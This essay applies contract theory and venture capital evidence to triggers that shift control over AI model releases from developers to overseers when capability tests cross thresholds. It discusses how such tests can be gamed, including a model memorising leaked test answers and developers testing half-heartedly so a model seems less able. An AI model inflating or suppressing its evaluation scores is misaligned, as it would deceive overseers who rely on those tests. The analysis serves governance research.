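# Triggers that shift control as AI capabilities cross thresholds

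## What a control-shifting trigger is and what it is made of

A control-shifting trigger is a rule under which a stated event changes who may decide something, or what someone must do. For example, a company building AI systems (the developer) might sign an agreement with an outside body (the overseer). If the developer's next model scores above a certain mark on a test of dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the overseer may delay the model's release until safeguards are in place. Otherwise, the developer decides when to release it.

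Rules like this are common in business. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) describes how lenders can seize property when a borrower misses a payment, and how some investors in start-ups take control of the board if earnings drop below a set figure. The AI case is unusual because a model's ability to help with a weapon leaves no record like the one a bank has of a missed payment, and people who have tested the same model can disagree about whether it has that ability.

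### The parts of a trigger

The one-sentence agreement above would cause trouble soon after signing because it leaves out most of what the two sides need to know. The table compares it with a fuller version, using invented numbers.

| Part | One-sentence agreement | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger variable | Score on a test of dangerous ability | Score on a named test of 100 tasks, with the model's safety filters off |
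| Threshold | "A certain mark" | 60 |
| Who measures | Not settled | A laboratory that both sides choose |
| Who declares the crossing | Not settled | The laboratory, in writing, within ten days |
| What shifts | The overseer may delay release | The same, for up to 90 days at a time |
| What happens if nobody acts | Not settled | No release without a test result |
| Who may change the rule | Not settled | Both sides together, and never during a test |

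The score is an easily checked stand-in for what the overseer cares about, which is whether somebody could use the model to do terrible harm. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, points out that company safety policies already treat a level of ability as a proxy for risk. Using a score in place of the ability adds a second proxy. Either proxy can be inaccurate, and the result is a false alarm (the trigger fires although the danger is absent) or a missed crossing (the danger is present and the trigger does not fire). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it to 40, for example, would catch more dangerous models but also hold up more harmless ones.

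Measuring a capability and declaring that it has crossed a threshold can be different people's jobs. A laboratory may record a score of 63, and somebody may then have to declare that 63 is a crossing. An automatic trigger needs no declaration, so the overseer's power exists as soon as the result comes in. When a trigger does need one, it matters a lot who makes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of the policy. The developer therefore made the decision itself. If the two officials decided to proceed, they told the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward, so the bodies that might have objected learned of the decision after it was made but before the release.

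An automatic trigger avoids that conflict of interest, but it leaves nobody with the authority to set aside an invalid score. If the test questions had leaked onto the internet and the model had memorised the answers, a score of 63 would still count.

A trigger can shift a duty or a power. "The developer must block questions about dangerous pathogens" is a safety obligation, while "The overseer may delay release" is an oversight power. The creditor in Hart's survey has a power, since after a default she can choose to seize assets, push the firm into bankruptcy, or wait. Choosing not to use a power on one occasion is a waiver. An obligation formally binds without anyone choosing to use it, but it does little good unless somebody notices a breach and can act on it. One trigger can create both, such as a duty to install filters and a power to delay the release until they work.

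The last two rows of the table are easy to forget. If the laboratory has no result by the planned release date and the developer may release anyway, the developer benefits from slow testing. If the release has to wait, slow testing benefits an overseer who wanted a delay anyway. A developer that can amend the rule alone can raise the threshold to 70 on the day its model scores 63.

### Control rights and incomplete contracts

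Nobody knows what the models will be able to do or which safeguards will work, so nobody can write an agreement that lists every safeguard for every kind of model. Such a list would leave nothing to decide, and the agreement would not need to shift power.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what should happen in every future situation. Hart's survey gives the example of a 1980 contract between IBM and Microsoft, which ideally would have said what to do if the internet took off, but no one could have drafted that clause at the time. Someone must still decide what to do when the unforeseen happens, and a control right is the right to make the decisions that the contract left open. Suppose a biotechnology firm is seeking a cure for diabetes when new research suggests that a different approach might be better. Whoever has the right to order the change, the founder or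 the investors, holds the control right.

It matters a good deal who that is. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a revised version of his Nobel lecture, describes a power plant that sets up next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to be important, because high-ash coal is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn. If the contract has no clause on ash, the mine may be within its rights to supply high-ash coal, and it can demand a high price for switching, since bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a lot. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered the cleaner coal. But then the mine's manager would need permission for everything and would have less reason to find better ways to run the mine. Giving all the control to either side has drawbacks.

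However, control can be transferred in parts. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes ownership as a bundle of decision rights. The agreement between developer and overseer transfers only the right to choose the release date, and only if the model crosses the threshold. The developer still decides whom to hire, what to train and what to charge. This kind of conditional transfer is called contingent control, which Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modeled formally in 1992.

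Control can shift on an event only if someone can show that the event happened. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if an outsider can establish it too. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* gives the courts as the standard example of such an outsider. The cost of digging the mine's coal is observable but not verifiable if the power plant's managers know it quite well after years of dealing with the mine but can't prove it to a judge.

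In the AI example, engineers on both sides might agree after a week with the model that it is dangerous. Their shared impression is observable but not verifiable, whereas a score of 63 is verifiable if both sides chose the test and the laboratory that ran it. Verifiability is the main reason to use a score, even though the engineers' impression may be the better guide to the danger.

### The if-then commitment

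The best-known early version of the idea for AI is the if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky worked on these commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and described them in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He credits the term to an earlier paper.

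Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "tripwire" capability is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing one, with a substantial chance of success. In his notes, he roughly defines this as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. If a model can do that, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot manage this should not release the model or even keep it.

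Determining whether a model has reached the tripwire is difficult. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and search engines, then see which group built a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers mostly run much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them probably couldn't give much help with building a weapon, but a good score doesn't show whether a model could.

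Partly for this reason, a commitment can include a buffer, so that safeguards become due when a model seems close to having the capability, not only once it clearly has it. Under Anthropic's early policy, which Karnofsky quotes, the company would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model that fell just short of the warning threshold at one test should then still be below the level of real concern at the next.

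The case for a conditional rule rests on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. An if-then commitment lets people decide now what they will do later. Karnofsky thought it could appeal both to people who expected the weapons capability at any moment and to people who doubted it would ever come, because the first group would expect real safeguards soon and the second would expect to pay for little more than some testing. He also hoped it would help companies plan, since a developer that forecasts a capability in two years knows how long it has to build the protections.

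This bargain works only if both camps can tell when the capability has arrived. Karnofsky conceded that completely ruling out a tripwire capability will probably never be possible. He also wrote that voluntary promises should not be expected to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and that the framework would need regulation behind it in the long run. An if-then commitment, as he described it, places obligations on the developer but gives nobody outside it a right to inspect, delay or forbid. He described boards, outside auditors and regulators as ways of keeping developers to their word, but control starts to shift only when one of them gets the power to act.

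The idea spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them with thresholds of some kind, though they call the effect of these frameworks uncertain. But the primer does not reliably describe what companies promise today. Anthropic built its policy on the if-then principle in 2023, then restructured it in February 2026 after finding preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated (Anthropic, 2026). A further revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect that July.

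### Four questions for any trigger

We can ask the same four questions about a start-up's earnings target, a bank's capital ratio and an AI test: how the drafters specified the trigger, who verified it, how people gamed it, and how they waived or rewrote it.

Specification is about wording. The British government has recommended that AI developers define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Many existing thresholds don't meet that standard. Pistillo argues that reasonable people could read the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's 2023 policy on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, differently. Companies also use different variables to define thresholds for what sounds like the same danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026)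 compares Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, and OpenAI's on what the model can do, so the same model can cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Even a clearly worded trigger can be hard to verify. Companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, as Anterola and colleagues note, which makes it difficult for third parties to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. The British standard assumes observers with the same information, but an overseer usually has less than the developer and may have only what the developer chooses to share.

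People can game a measure without cheating. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a school that ties teachers' pay to test scores may draw their effort away from things that are hard to measure, such as developing pupils' creativity. A developer whose release date depends on a score faces a similar temptation. A model can seem less able than it is if testers prompt it poorly or give it too few tools, and Karnofsky's answer is to have experienced people try seriously to get its best performance. A developer that would lose control if the model did well has little reason to try so hard. Hart mentions a cruder case, in which an entrepreneur who expects investors to replace him if the firm does well might throw money away to make a good year look bad.

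Renegotiation, finally, means changing the terms, often once the trigger has fired or is about to. Both renegotiation and waivers can be justified, since an overseer ought to waive a false alarm and a rule written in 2023 may fit the models of 2026 badly. But the parties learn most about whether a threshold makes sense as a model gets close to it, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from moving it. Some commitments include a way out from the start. Karnofsky suggested that voluntary ones could contain "escape clauses", which would let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the commitments was close to building more capable models. Whether such a clause is prudent or a loophole depends largely on who decides that the rival is close, and in a voluntary policy that is normally the developer.

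## When it pays to let control depend on events

A developer and an overseer would not need thresholds if one of them were permanently in charge. The best-known argument for letting control shift comes from corporate finance. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) asked who should control a project when an entrepreneur has the idea but no money and an investor has plenty of money. They found that under some conditions, control should depend on how the project is going rather than belong permanently to either of them.

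### The Aghion-Bolton model

The entrepreneur values money and private benefits. Private benefits are whatever he gets from running the project that he can't put in a bank, such as personal satisfaction, a reputation that will help with his next venture or, less innocently, jobs for his relatives. The investor values only money. Events happen in this order:

1. The two sign a contract and the investor pays for the project. The contract settles how they will share the money and who will have control.
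2. Both learn the state of the world, such as whether the product is any good. The state is observable but not verifiable.
3. A verifiable signal arrives, such as the year's profit. It usually matches the state, but not always.
4. The two may renegotiate.
5. Whoever has control chooses an action, such as expanding the business or stopping. The contract is incomplete and does not prescribe the action.
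6. The project pays off.

Many investors compete to fund the project, so the entrepreneur can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, at signing and in any later renegotiation. The investor accepts any contract that returns her money on average.

Fixed control works well when one party always prefers the action with the highest total value. If that party is the entrepreneur, he can keep control and pay the investor out of the proceeds. If the most profitable action is always the best overall, the investor can have control. The difficult case is when each wants the best action in only one state. The entrepreneur always wants to expand, the investor never does, and expanding is best only when the product is good.

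### A worked example

Suppose that the project costs 85 and that the good and bad states are equally likely. The numbers are invented.

| State and action | Investor (money) | Entrepreneur (private benefits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state, expand | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Good state, stop | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Bad state, expand | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Bad state, stop | 80 | 10 | 90 |

The best plan is to expand in the good state and stop in the bad one, for an average total of 125.

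If the entrepreneur has control, he wants to expand in both states. The investor gets 100 half the time and 20 the other half, an average of 60, so she won't put up 85. Renegotiation doesn't change this. In the bad state, she would gain 60 if he stopped and he would lose only 40, so she would be willing to pay him to stop. But he makes the offer, so he asks for the full 60, which leaves her with 20, as before, and the project isn't funded.

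If the investor has control, she stops in both states and gets 105 on average. The project goes ahead, but the total is 115, 10 less than it could be. The loss comes from the good state, where expanding would cost her 30 and give the entrepreneur an extra 50. He would pay her the 30 to expand, but he has no money and can't transfer his satisfaction to her. Because investors compete, he can demand a payment up front, but she can afford at most 20 (105 minus 85). Even if he saves all of it, he is 10 short of the 30.

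This argument depends on the entrepreneur having no money, so that only the investor can pay the other side to give way. Hart notes that if both could pay, they would always bargain their way to the best action, whoever started with control.

Now suppose the contract makes control depend on the state, so that the entrepreneur decides when it is good and the investor decides when it is bad. He expands, she stops, and the total is 125. The investor gets 100 or 80, an average of 90, which covers the cost and leaves 5 to pay him up front. Both are as selfish as before, but the contract puts each in charge only when their selfish choice is also the best one overall.

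But a court can't see the state, so control has to follow the signal. Let *b* be the probability that the signal is right. When it is wrongly bad, the investor gets control of a good project, stops it and collects 130 instead of 100. When it is wrongly good, the entrepreneur expands a bad project and the investor gets 20 instead of 80. Averaged over the two states, a signal that was always wrong would cost the investor 15, so her return is 90 − 15(1 − *b*). She needs 85, so *b* must be at least two thirds. If the signal were no better than a coin toss, she would get 82.5 and the deal would fall through.

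This is the basic case for a control-shifting trigger. It also shows that a poor test can be worse than an imprecise one, because the parties would not sign at all if the test's accuracy were below a certain level.

### A gap in the main result

The example allows only a fixed payment to the entrepreneur and gives him all the bargaining power, and both restrictions matter. If the investor could make the offers, she would pay him 40 to stop in the bad state and keep the other 40, so entrepreneur control would return her 70. That is still too little for this project, but enough for one costing 65.

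The fixed payment matters more. Jukka Vauhkonen pointed out that Aghion and Bolton had overlooked contracts in which the investor keeps control whatever happens, but the entrepreneur gets a share of the money if the signal is good. His comment is reprinted in *Essays on financial contracting* (Vauhkonen 2004).

In the worked example, the entrepreneur's share is 30/130, or about 23 percent. When the project is good and the signal is right, stopping would bring in 130, of which the investor would get 100 and the entrepreneur 30. The entrepreneur offers to give up his share if she expands. She then gets all 100 from expanding, so she loses nothing by agreeing, and he gets his 60. In the bad state she stops and keeps 80. Her average return is 90 and the total is 125, as under contingent control. But the share has to depend on the signal. If he got 23 percent in both states, her return would fall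 to about 81 and she wouldn't fund the project.

With an unreliable signal, the new contract is better for the investor than contingent control, because she still makes the decision even when a bad project looks good. Vauhkonen shows that for contingent control to do strictly better, the investor must also get more money in the bad state from expanding than from stopping and giving up the entrepreneur's share. Here she gets 20 from expanding and about 61.5 from stopping, so the condition fails by about 41.5. It also fails by 25 in Aghion and Bolton's own numerical example.

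This weakens the case for shifting control but not for using a trigger, because both contracts must make something depend on a verifiable event. The parties can shift either control or money, and money may be enough if they can write a sufficiently clever payment rule. For example, an overseer of AI might keep a permanent right to delay releases and pay or otherwise reward a developer whose model passes.

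Control can also shift in stages. In *Financial contracts and contingent control rights*, Vauhkonen (2003) adds a middle signal to the model and finds that shared control can be best after that signal, with the entrepreneur in charge after a good signal and the investor after a bad one. In his version of shared control, a coin toss settles disagreements, or, more realistically, the vote of a board member who belongs to neither side does. Similarly, a middling score on an AI test could mean that both sides must sign off on a release, with an independent person casting the deciding vote if they disagree.

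### Tougher control after bad results

The argument so far does not require control to pass to the outsider after bad news. Hart describes a start-up that does so well that its founder is no longer the right person to run it, perhaps because his creativity gets in the way of professional management. The founder would resist leaving, so it would be efficient for the investor to have control after success. Yet venture capital contracts generally give the investor control when a firm does badly.

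Hart suggests this is because a founder who will lose his company if it succeeds has less reason to make it succeed. Yerramilli (2011), in *Moral hazard, hold-up, and the optimal allocation of control rights*, models this with a manager whose hidden effort makes the good state more likely and a verifiable but imperfect measure of performance. Only two arrangements can be best: the investor always has control, or the manager keeps it if and only if the measure is high. The conditional arrangement is more likely to be best when the measure is more accurate.

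*A Theory of Debt and Equity* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1994) uses control more directly to discipline a manager. Outsiders can't see whether she works hard. Later they see a profit figure and form an impression of the firm's prospects that they could not prove in court. Whichever of them has control then stops the project or lets it continue. The manager enjoys running the project, so the threat of a stop after bad results gives her a reason to work. But whoever has control must carry out the threat even when continuing would by then be worth more.

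A creditor in control will stop some projects that are worth continuing, because of what she is owed. Suppose stopping yields 50 for certain, while continuing yields either 120 or nothing with equal probability. Continuing is worth 60 on average, so someone who owned the whole firm would continue. A creditor owed 50 gets all of it if the firm stops, but only 25 on average if it continues. Shareholders get nothing if it stops and 35 on average if it continues. The creditor therefore stops a project that the shareholders would have continued.

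In Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme, shareholders have control after good results and creditors after bad ones. Creditors are too cautious once the results are in, but a manager who knows that cautious creditors will take over after a bad year has a stronger reason to avoid one.

Dewatripont and Tirole's theory doesn't strictly require control to move. Yerramilli notes that they acknowledge a single outsider with a complicated enough pay scheme could achieve the same result. The theory also depends on intervention being the safer choice. If intervening made the firm riskier, shareholders would be eager to do it and creditors would be reluctant.

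### Renegotiation and commitment

Renegotiation seems harmless, since two people who agree to change their deal presumably both expect to gain. In the worked example, it corrects some errors but not others. If the project is bad but the signal is good, the entrepreneur has control. Both can see that the project is bad, stopping it raises the total from 70 to 90, and the investor has the money to pay him to stop. If the project is good but the signal is bad, the investor stops it, and the entrepreneur can't afford to pay her to continue.

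Renegotiation causes trouble because people plan around it. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. Once they have studied, the test has served its purpose and everyone would be happier if she cancelled it. But pupils who expect her to cancel it may not study.

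An overseer may threaten to delay a release unless the safeguards are ready by June. Once June comes, though, delaying the release can't change how hard the developer worked in the spring. If the safeguards are nearly ready by then, both sides may prefer a compromise, and a developer who foresees this in January has less reason to hurry.

In 1988 Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed a related problem for buyers and sellers who have to invest before they trade. They assumed that a court can't tell who is at fault when a trade falls through, so either side may be able to hold out for better terms. Tirole uses the same idea in an example about a research unit working for a customer. Suppose a successful invention is worth 100 to the customer, and the contract promises the researcher 80 so that he will work hard. When he succeeds, the customer can reject the invention and pretend it is useless.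 Both know it isn't, so they bargain again and split the 100 equally. The researcher expects 50, whatever the contract promised, and works less. Under these assumptions no contract can credibly promise him more than half.

One possible remedy is to give rights to a third party. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The firm promises its workers large severance payments, which make it expensive to cut output, so a competitor that entered would find little room in the market. But if the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers can both gain by cancelling the severance terms, cutting output and sharing the savings. When the firm and its workers have the same information, the competitor foresees this renegotiation, so the promise does not deter it from entering.

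The workers, a third party to the contest between the two firms, held a real right, but it was useless as a commitment because they were willing to sell it.

Private information changes the result. If the firm or its workers know something the other side doesn't, they may not agree on new terms at once, so the original promise can have some deterrent effect. Dewatripont and Maskin show that two parties can sometimes gain by arranging in advance not to observe something, because they can't use what they don't know to reopen the deal. Deliberate ignorance would be a strange principle for AI oversight, though, because an overseer who knows little about a model may be harder to talk out of a delay but is also more likely to miss the danger.

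Economists disagree about how much a third party can help in disputes like the researcher's. *Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes an architect and a builder who both know how well each has worked, though no court can tell. Under their contract, both report what they know, and both pay a fine to a third party if their reports differ. The fine destroys nothing, so the three have no shared reason to cancel it. If the only punishment were to knock the building down, the architect and builder would renegotiate to save it.

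Hart and Moore had doubted this kind of solution because the third party might secretly agree with the builder to extract a fine from the architect and share it. Baliga and Sjöström reply that the secret deal would itself be hard to enforce, because the third party could keep the whole fine and deny having received it, and whoever enforces the deal could not tell whether that was true. Their argument holds if conspirators are no better at enforcing agreements than everyone else.

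Tirole, by contrast, finds that adding third parties does not lift the researcher's limit of one half. This may be because fines deter only people who can pay them, and his researcher has no money and his customer's losses are limited too.

Having more parties to a contract can also make it harder to renegotiate. *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* (Bolton, 2014) reviews work showing that a firm with many creditors is less tempted to default on purpose, because renegotiating with all of them is difficult. The same difficulty hurts a firm that needs new terms because it has run out of cash, so firms at high risk of running out may do better with debt that is easy to renegotiate. An AI trigger could similarly require several independent bodies to approve a waiver. This makes sense if false alarms are rare, but if they are common, the developer will often need waivers,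 and slowing every one could do more harm than the occasional bad waiver.

A developer can also commit itself through physical investment. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts a contract, which the parties can quickly undo if they both want to, with an investment in physical capital, which they can't. If a developer builds its computing system so that a model cannot leave a secure facility, that commitment is harder to undo than a signed agreement.

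### Applying the model to AI

In the AI version of the worked example, the developer is the entrepreneur and the overseer is the investor. Expanding means releasing a new model, and stopping means holding it back. In the bad state, the model is dangerous. The signal is a test. The analogy is useful, but several of the example's premises change for AI.

The entrepreneur accepts a trigger because he needs 85 from the investor. A developer that already has plenty of money may not need funding from its overseer. It might still accept a trigger in return for something else, such as a government contract, access to secure computing or the goodwill of its staff. Otherwise the trigger would have to come from a law, which doesn't need the developer's consent.

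Bargaining also depends on who has money. In Aghion and Bolton's model the insider is poor and the outsider is rich, so only the outsider can buy concessions. The positions are reversed when a small board oversees a developer worth billions. The board couldn't pay the developer to hold back a model if the trigger missed a threshold crossing, but the developer may have many ways to persuade the board to allow a model after the trigger has fired. Forbidding payments to the board helps, though influence can take other forms, such as future jobs.

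The biggest difference is what sets off the trigger. In finance, control usually moves to the outsider after failure, which the entrepreneur would have tried to avoid anyway. An AI trigger fires after technical success, so by Hart's and Yerramilli's reasoning, it weakens the developer's incentive to succeed.

However, while a founder who stops trying to sell his product wastes the investor's money, a developer that avoids making its model good at designing pathogens may benefit everyone. The temptation to test half-heartedly is a more serious problem, because it lowers *b*, which Aghion and Bolton treat as given. If *b* falls far enough, having the trigger may be worse than having none. The obvious remedy is testing by people who lose nothing when the model scores well, provided that they get enough access and time.

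The parties can also choose a better event to trigger the shift. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the threat of losing control disciplines the manager because poor profits are evidence of too little effort, but a high score on a capability test is no evidence that a developer has neglected safety. If control shifts only when a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards fail a test, the overseer takes over after a failure, as in finance, and the developer has a reason to build better safeguards because they let it keep control. This requires a reliable test of the safeguards too, which may be no easier to design than a test of the capability.

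An overseer also needs a reason to use its power well. The investor in the model stops a bad project because she loses money if it continues. An official or trustee may lose nothing, or may be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product. Someone who faces only blame resembles the creditor in Dewatripont and Tirole's theory and will hold back too many AI systems. This excess caution may be tolerable as a deterrent if control passes to such people only occasionally. A board whose members own shares in the developer is biased toward holding back too few.

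Some people would object that holding a model back is not cautious, because a less careful rival could get ahead. If they are right, the most cautious overseer would be the most eager to release the model, so appointing someone who fears disaster would not lead to more delays. The theory cannot settle this dispute.

In the model, only the two parties' interests count, so any renegotiation that leaves both better off raises the total benefit. With AI, most of the people who would suffer from a disaster have no part in the negotiation. Suppose that releasing a dangerous AI system is worth 50 to the developer, that the overseer would want 20 to allow it, and that the expected harm to everyone else is 500. Any bribe or favour worth between 20 and 50 benefits both the developer and the overseer, while everyone else bears the expected harm of 500.

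Bolton describes a milder version in lending. A firm that borrows from new lenders may make its existing lenders less likely to be repaid, without asking them. Existing lenders try to protect themselves with contract clauses, but these generally bind only the borrower. A property right, such as a registered claim on a building, also binds outsiders who deal with the borrower later.

An agreement between a developer and its overseer also binds only the two of them. If the developer sells the model to another company, the buyer may owe the overseer nothing, whereas a law can impose the duty on whoever has the model. A public authority can also represent people outside the agreement, and publishing every waiver with its reasons would at least let them object. Officials can make bad deals too, but these points still mean that agreement between the developer and the overseer is not enough to justify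 changing the terms.

Disagreement about the danger complicates matters further. Aghion and Bolton assume that both parties see the true state once it arrives. Bolton recalls that in their first version, the entrepreneur was more optimistic than the investor about risky projects. The entrepreneur wanted to keep control where the two disagreed most and was willing to give it up where they disagreed less. Other economists almost unanimously advised Aghion and Bolton to drop the difference in optimism because incomplete contracts were already unorthodox enough, so they replaced it with private benefits.

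The discarded version may fit AI better. Developers and overseers can sincerely disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and they may well disagree most about the most capable models, where control matters most. A developer would then want to keep control in the same cases where the overseer wants it. But a developer that thinks a dangerous capability is very unlikely should expect to lose little by signing a trigger. Its optimism makes early agreement easier, and a test both accepted beforehand gives them something to go by when they later disagree.

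Finally, the parties in Aghion and Bolton's model care only about average payoffs, and they can survive their mistakes. An investor who funds many projects can lose 60 on one and recover it on the others. But nobody can take back an AI model once its weights are on the internet, and a large enough disaster leaves no later projects to make up for the loss.

In the worked example, with a signal that is right nine times in ten, contingent control produces an average total of 123 even without renegotiation, compared with 115 if the investor always decides. However, a dangerous project goes ahead in one case out of twenty. If each of those cases also caused more than 160 in harm to other people, the advantage of 8 would disappear, and it would be better to leave the overseer in charge all the time.

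That is an argument for permanent oversight of anything that could cause an enormous loss, but the parties may be able to make the loss smaller instead. A developer could first release a model to a few hundred customers through its own servers, where it can switch the model off, and ask for control over a wider release only after that has gone well. Contingent control is much easier to defend for steps the developer can reverse. Publishing the weights can't be reversed, so the developer would need either a far more accurate test or somebody else's permission every time.

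## Venture capital contracts

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them later at a large profit. Their position is close to the investor's in Aghion and Bolton's model. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) examined whether real contracts shift control as the theory predicts. They read the agreements for 213 rounds of investment in 119 American companies by 14 venture capital firms between 1986 and 1999.

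The sample isn't random. Kaplan and Strömberg already had relationships with the 14 firms, which were probably better than average, and they had documents for only 59 percent of the rounds that the companies completed. Most of the deals date from 1996 to early 1999, when venture investing was unusually successful.

### How control moves

When a round closed, investors had a majority on the board in 25 percent of cases and founders in 14 percent. In the other 61 percent, neither side had a majority, so outside directors acceptable to both could settle a dispute. In 18 percent of rounds, the contract gave investors control of the board if the company did badly. Control of shareholder votes, which a company may need for a large acquisition or a sale of assets, could switch in 18 percent of all rounds and 25 percent of first rounds. Founders earned some of their shares by meeting targets or staying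 with the company, and those who fell short had fewer votes.

Investors can also lose control when a company succeeds. They usually hold preferred stock, which carries special rights, such as being paid first if the company is sold. In 95 percent of rounds, these shares automatically became ordinary shares, without the special rights, if the company sold shares to the public at a high enough price. The median contract set that price at three times what the investors had paid. Under that contract, an investor who paid $2 a share would lose the special rights in an offering at $6 but keep them at $5.

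Neither side can declare this condition met on its own, because new investors have to pay the required price. In the contracts Kaplan and Strömberg studied, automatic conversion never depended on profit or sales, which a company's own managers report. An AI agreement could also specify in advance the event that would end the overseer's power, and choose one that neither the developer nor the overseer can declare alone.

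Control therefore tends to pass gradually from investor to founder as results improve. Vauhkonen included a middle signal in his model to explain this pattern.

### The events that set off the triggers

Almost 73 percent of the rounds made some right depend on a later event. The right could be to money, votes, board seats or the next instalment of funding. The table leaves out automatic conversion, and one round can appear in several rows.

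| Event | Rounds where any right depended on it | Rounds where board seats depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 17.4% | 0.5% |
| Non-financial results | 8.9% | 0% |
| Specific actions, such as hiring an executive | 11.3% | 0.5% |
| Missed dividend or buy-back payment | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Later share sales or valuations | 21.1% | 0% |
| Founder staying with the company | 40.8% | 0% |

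Performance determined who got board seats in only one round (0.5 percent). Board control nearly always depended on whether the company missed a payment. In 79 percent of rounds, investors could demand that the company buy back their shares, typically after five years, and some contracts gave them control of the board if it failed to pay. A missed payment is easy to prove and hard to disguise. Investors were more willing to use performance to decide how many shares a founder earned or whether the next instalment was due, because a mistake there would do less harm than losing the company.

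The few clauses that did tie control to performance or actions are still useful examples of drafting. One gave investors a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Both sides can check whether someone has been hired by the deadline, but the clause doesn't require the new chief executive to be competent. Another contract let the investor demand its money back until the company hired a chief executive acceptable to the investor. That wording rules out a token appointment, but it lets the investor decide who is acceptable.

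Another clause gave investors voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed figure. The company has to calculate its earnings anyway, under accounting rules that neither side wrote. Managers can still influence reported earnings, for example by postponing spending until the next year.

A third clause let the founder veto a sale of the company for three years, as long as revenue and pre-tax profit reached at least 80 percent of the business plan. The plan was written down from the start, so checking the condition only requires comparing the accounts with it. The weakness is that a founder who expects such a clause has a reason to forecast low figures in the plan.

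Some clauses were less precise. Under one contract, employees earned shares when the company released a second major version of its product with "significant new functionality", a phrase about as open to argument as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance". Other contracts relied on an outside party's decision, such as the approval of a patent or a drug.

### When good measures are scarce

Founders often earn their shares through time vesting. A founder who leaves early, or whom the board dismisses, has to give up the shares he hasn't yet earned, usually for very little. The trigger is his departure, which is easy to prove, but the board decides whether he deserves to stay, a judgment that nobody could write into a contract.

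Kaplan and Strömberg found that investors relied more on time vesting and less on explicit benchmarks in industries with volatile share prices, heavy research spending and small total sales. They suggest that benchmarks in these industries are noisier measures of how well a company is doing. Founders judged by a noisy benchmark lose out when they have bad luck. They are also tempted to game it, as teachers are when their pay depends on test scores.

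This would matter a great deal for AI, where good measures are scarce, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kaplan and Strömberg offer it only as "one interpretation", and they inferred the noise from the type of industry. In companies that had no revenue yet, whose prospects must have been among the hardest to measure, more of the founder's stake depended on benchmarks than in other companies, and much more depended on time vesting.

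The later paper *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (Kaplan and Strömberg 2004) took better measures of risk from the internal memos in which investors had set out the strengths and risks of 67 of these companies. Founders facing risks outside their control, such as unknown demand for a new product, had more pay that depended on results, when they should have had less if noise discouraged benchmarks. But when the main worry was whether a complicated technology or strategy could be made to work, founders had slightly less of this kind of pay and more vesting. This gives some support to the explanation based on gaming and little to the one based on noise. Even the extra vesting may instead be meant to keep a founder the company can't do without.

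Habit probably explains some of the pattern too. The use of benchmarks varied widely among venture firms and was lower in California. Bengtsson and Bernhardt (2012), in *Different Problem, Same Solution*, examined 4,561 venture contracts and found that each investor tends to reuse familiar terms, so economists may have overstated how carefully investors tailor contracts to companies.

Researchers also can't tell from contracts how often founders gamed a benchmark, only what investors did to prevent it. Cornelli and Yosha theorized in 1998 that founders make early results look better than they are to secure the next instalment of funding. Their remedy is to let the investor convert to ordinary shares on terms that shrink the founder's stake, which a founder risks triggering by exaggerating success. Kaplan and Strömberg doubt that this explains real contracts, in which investors typically convert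 only at a successful public offering or sale.

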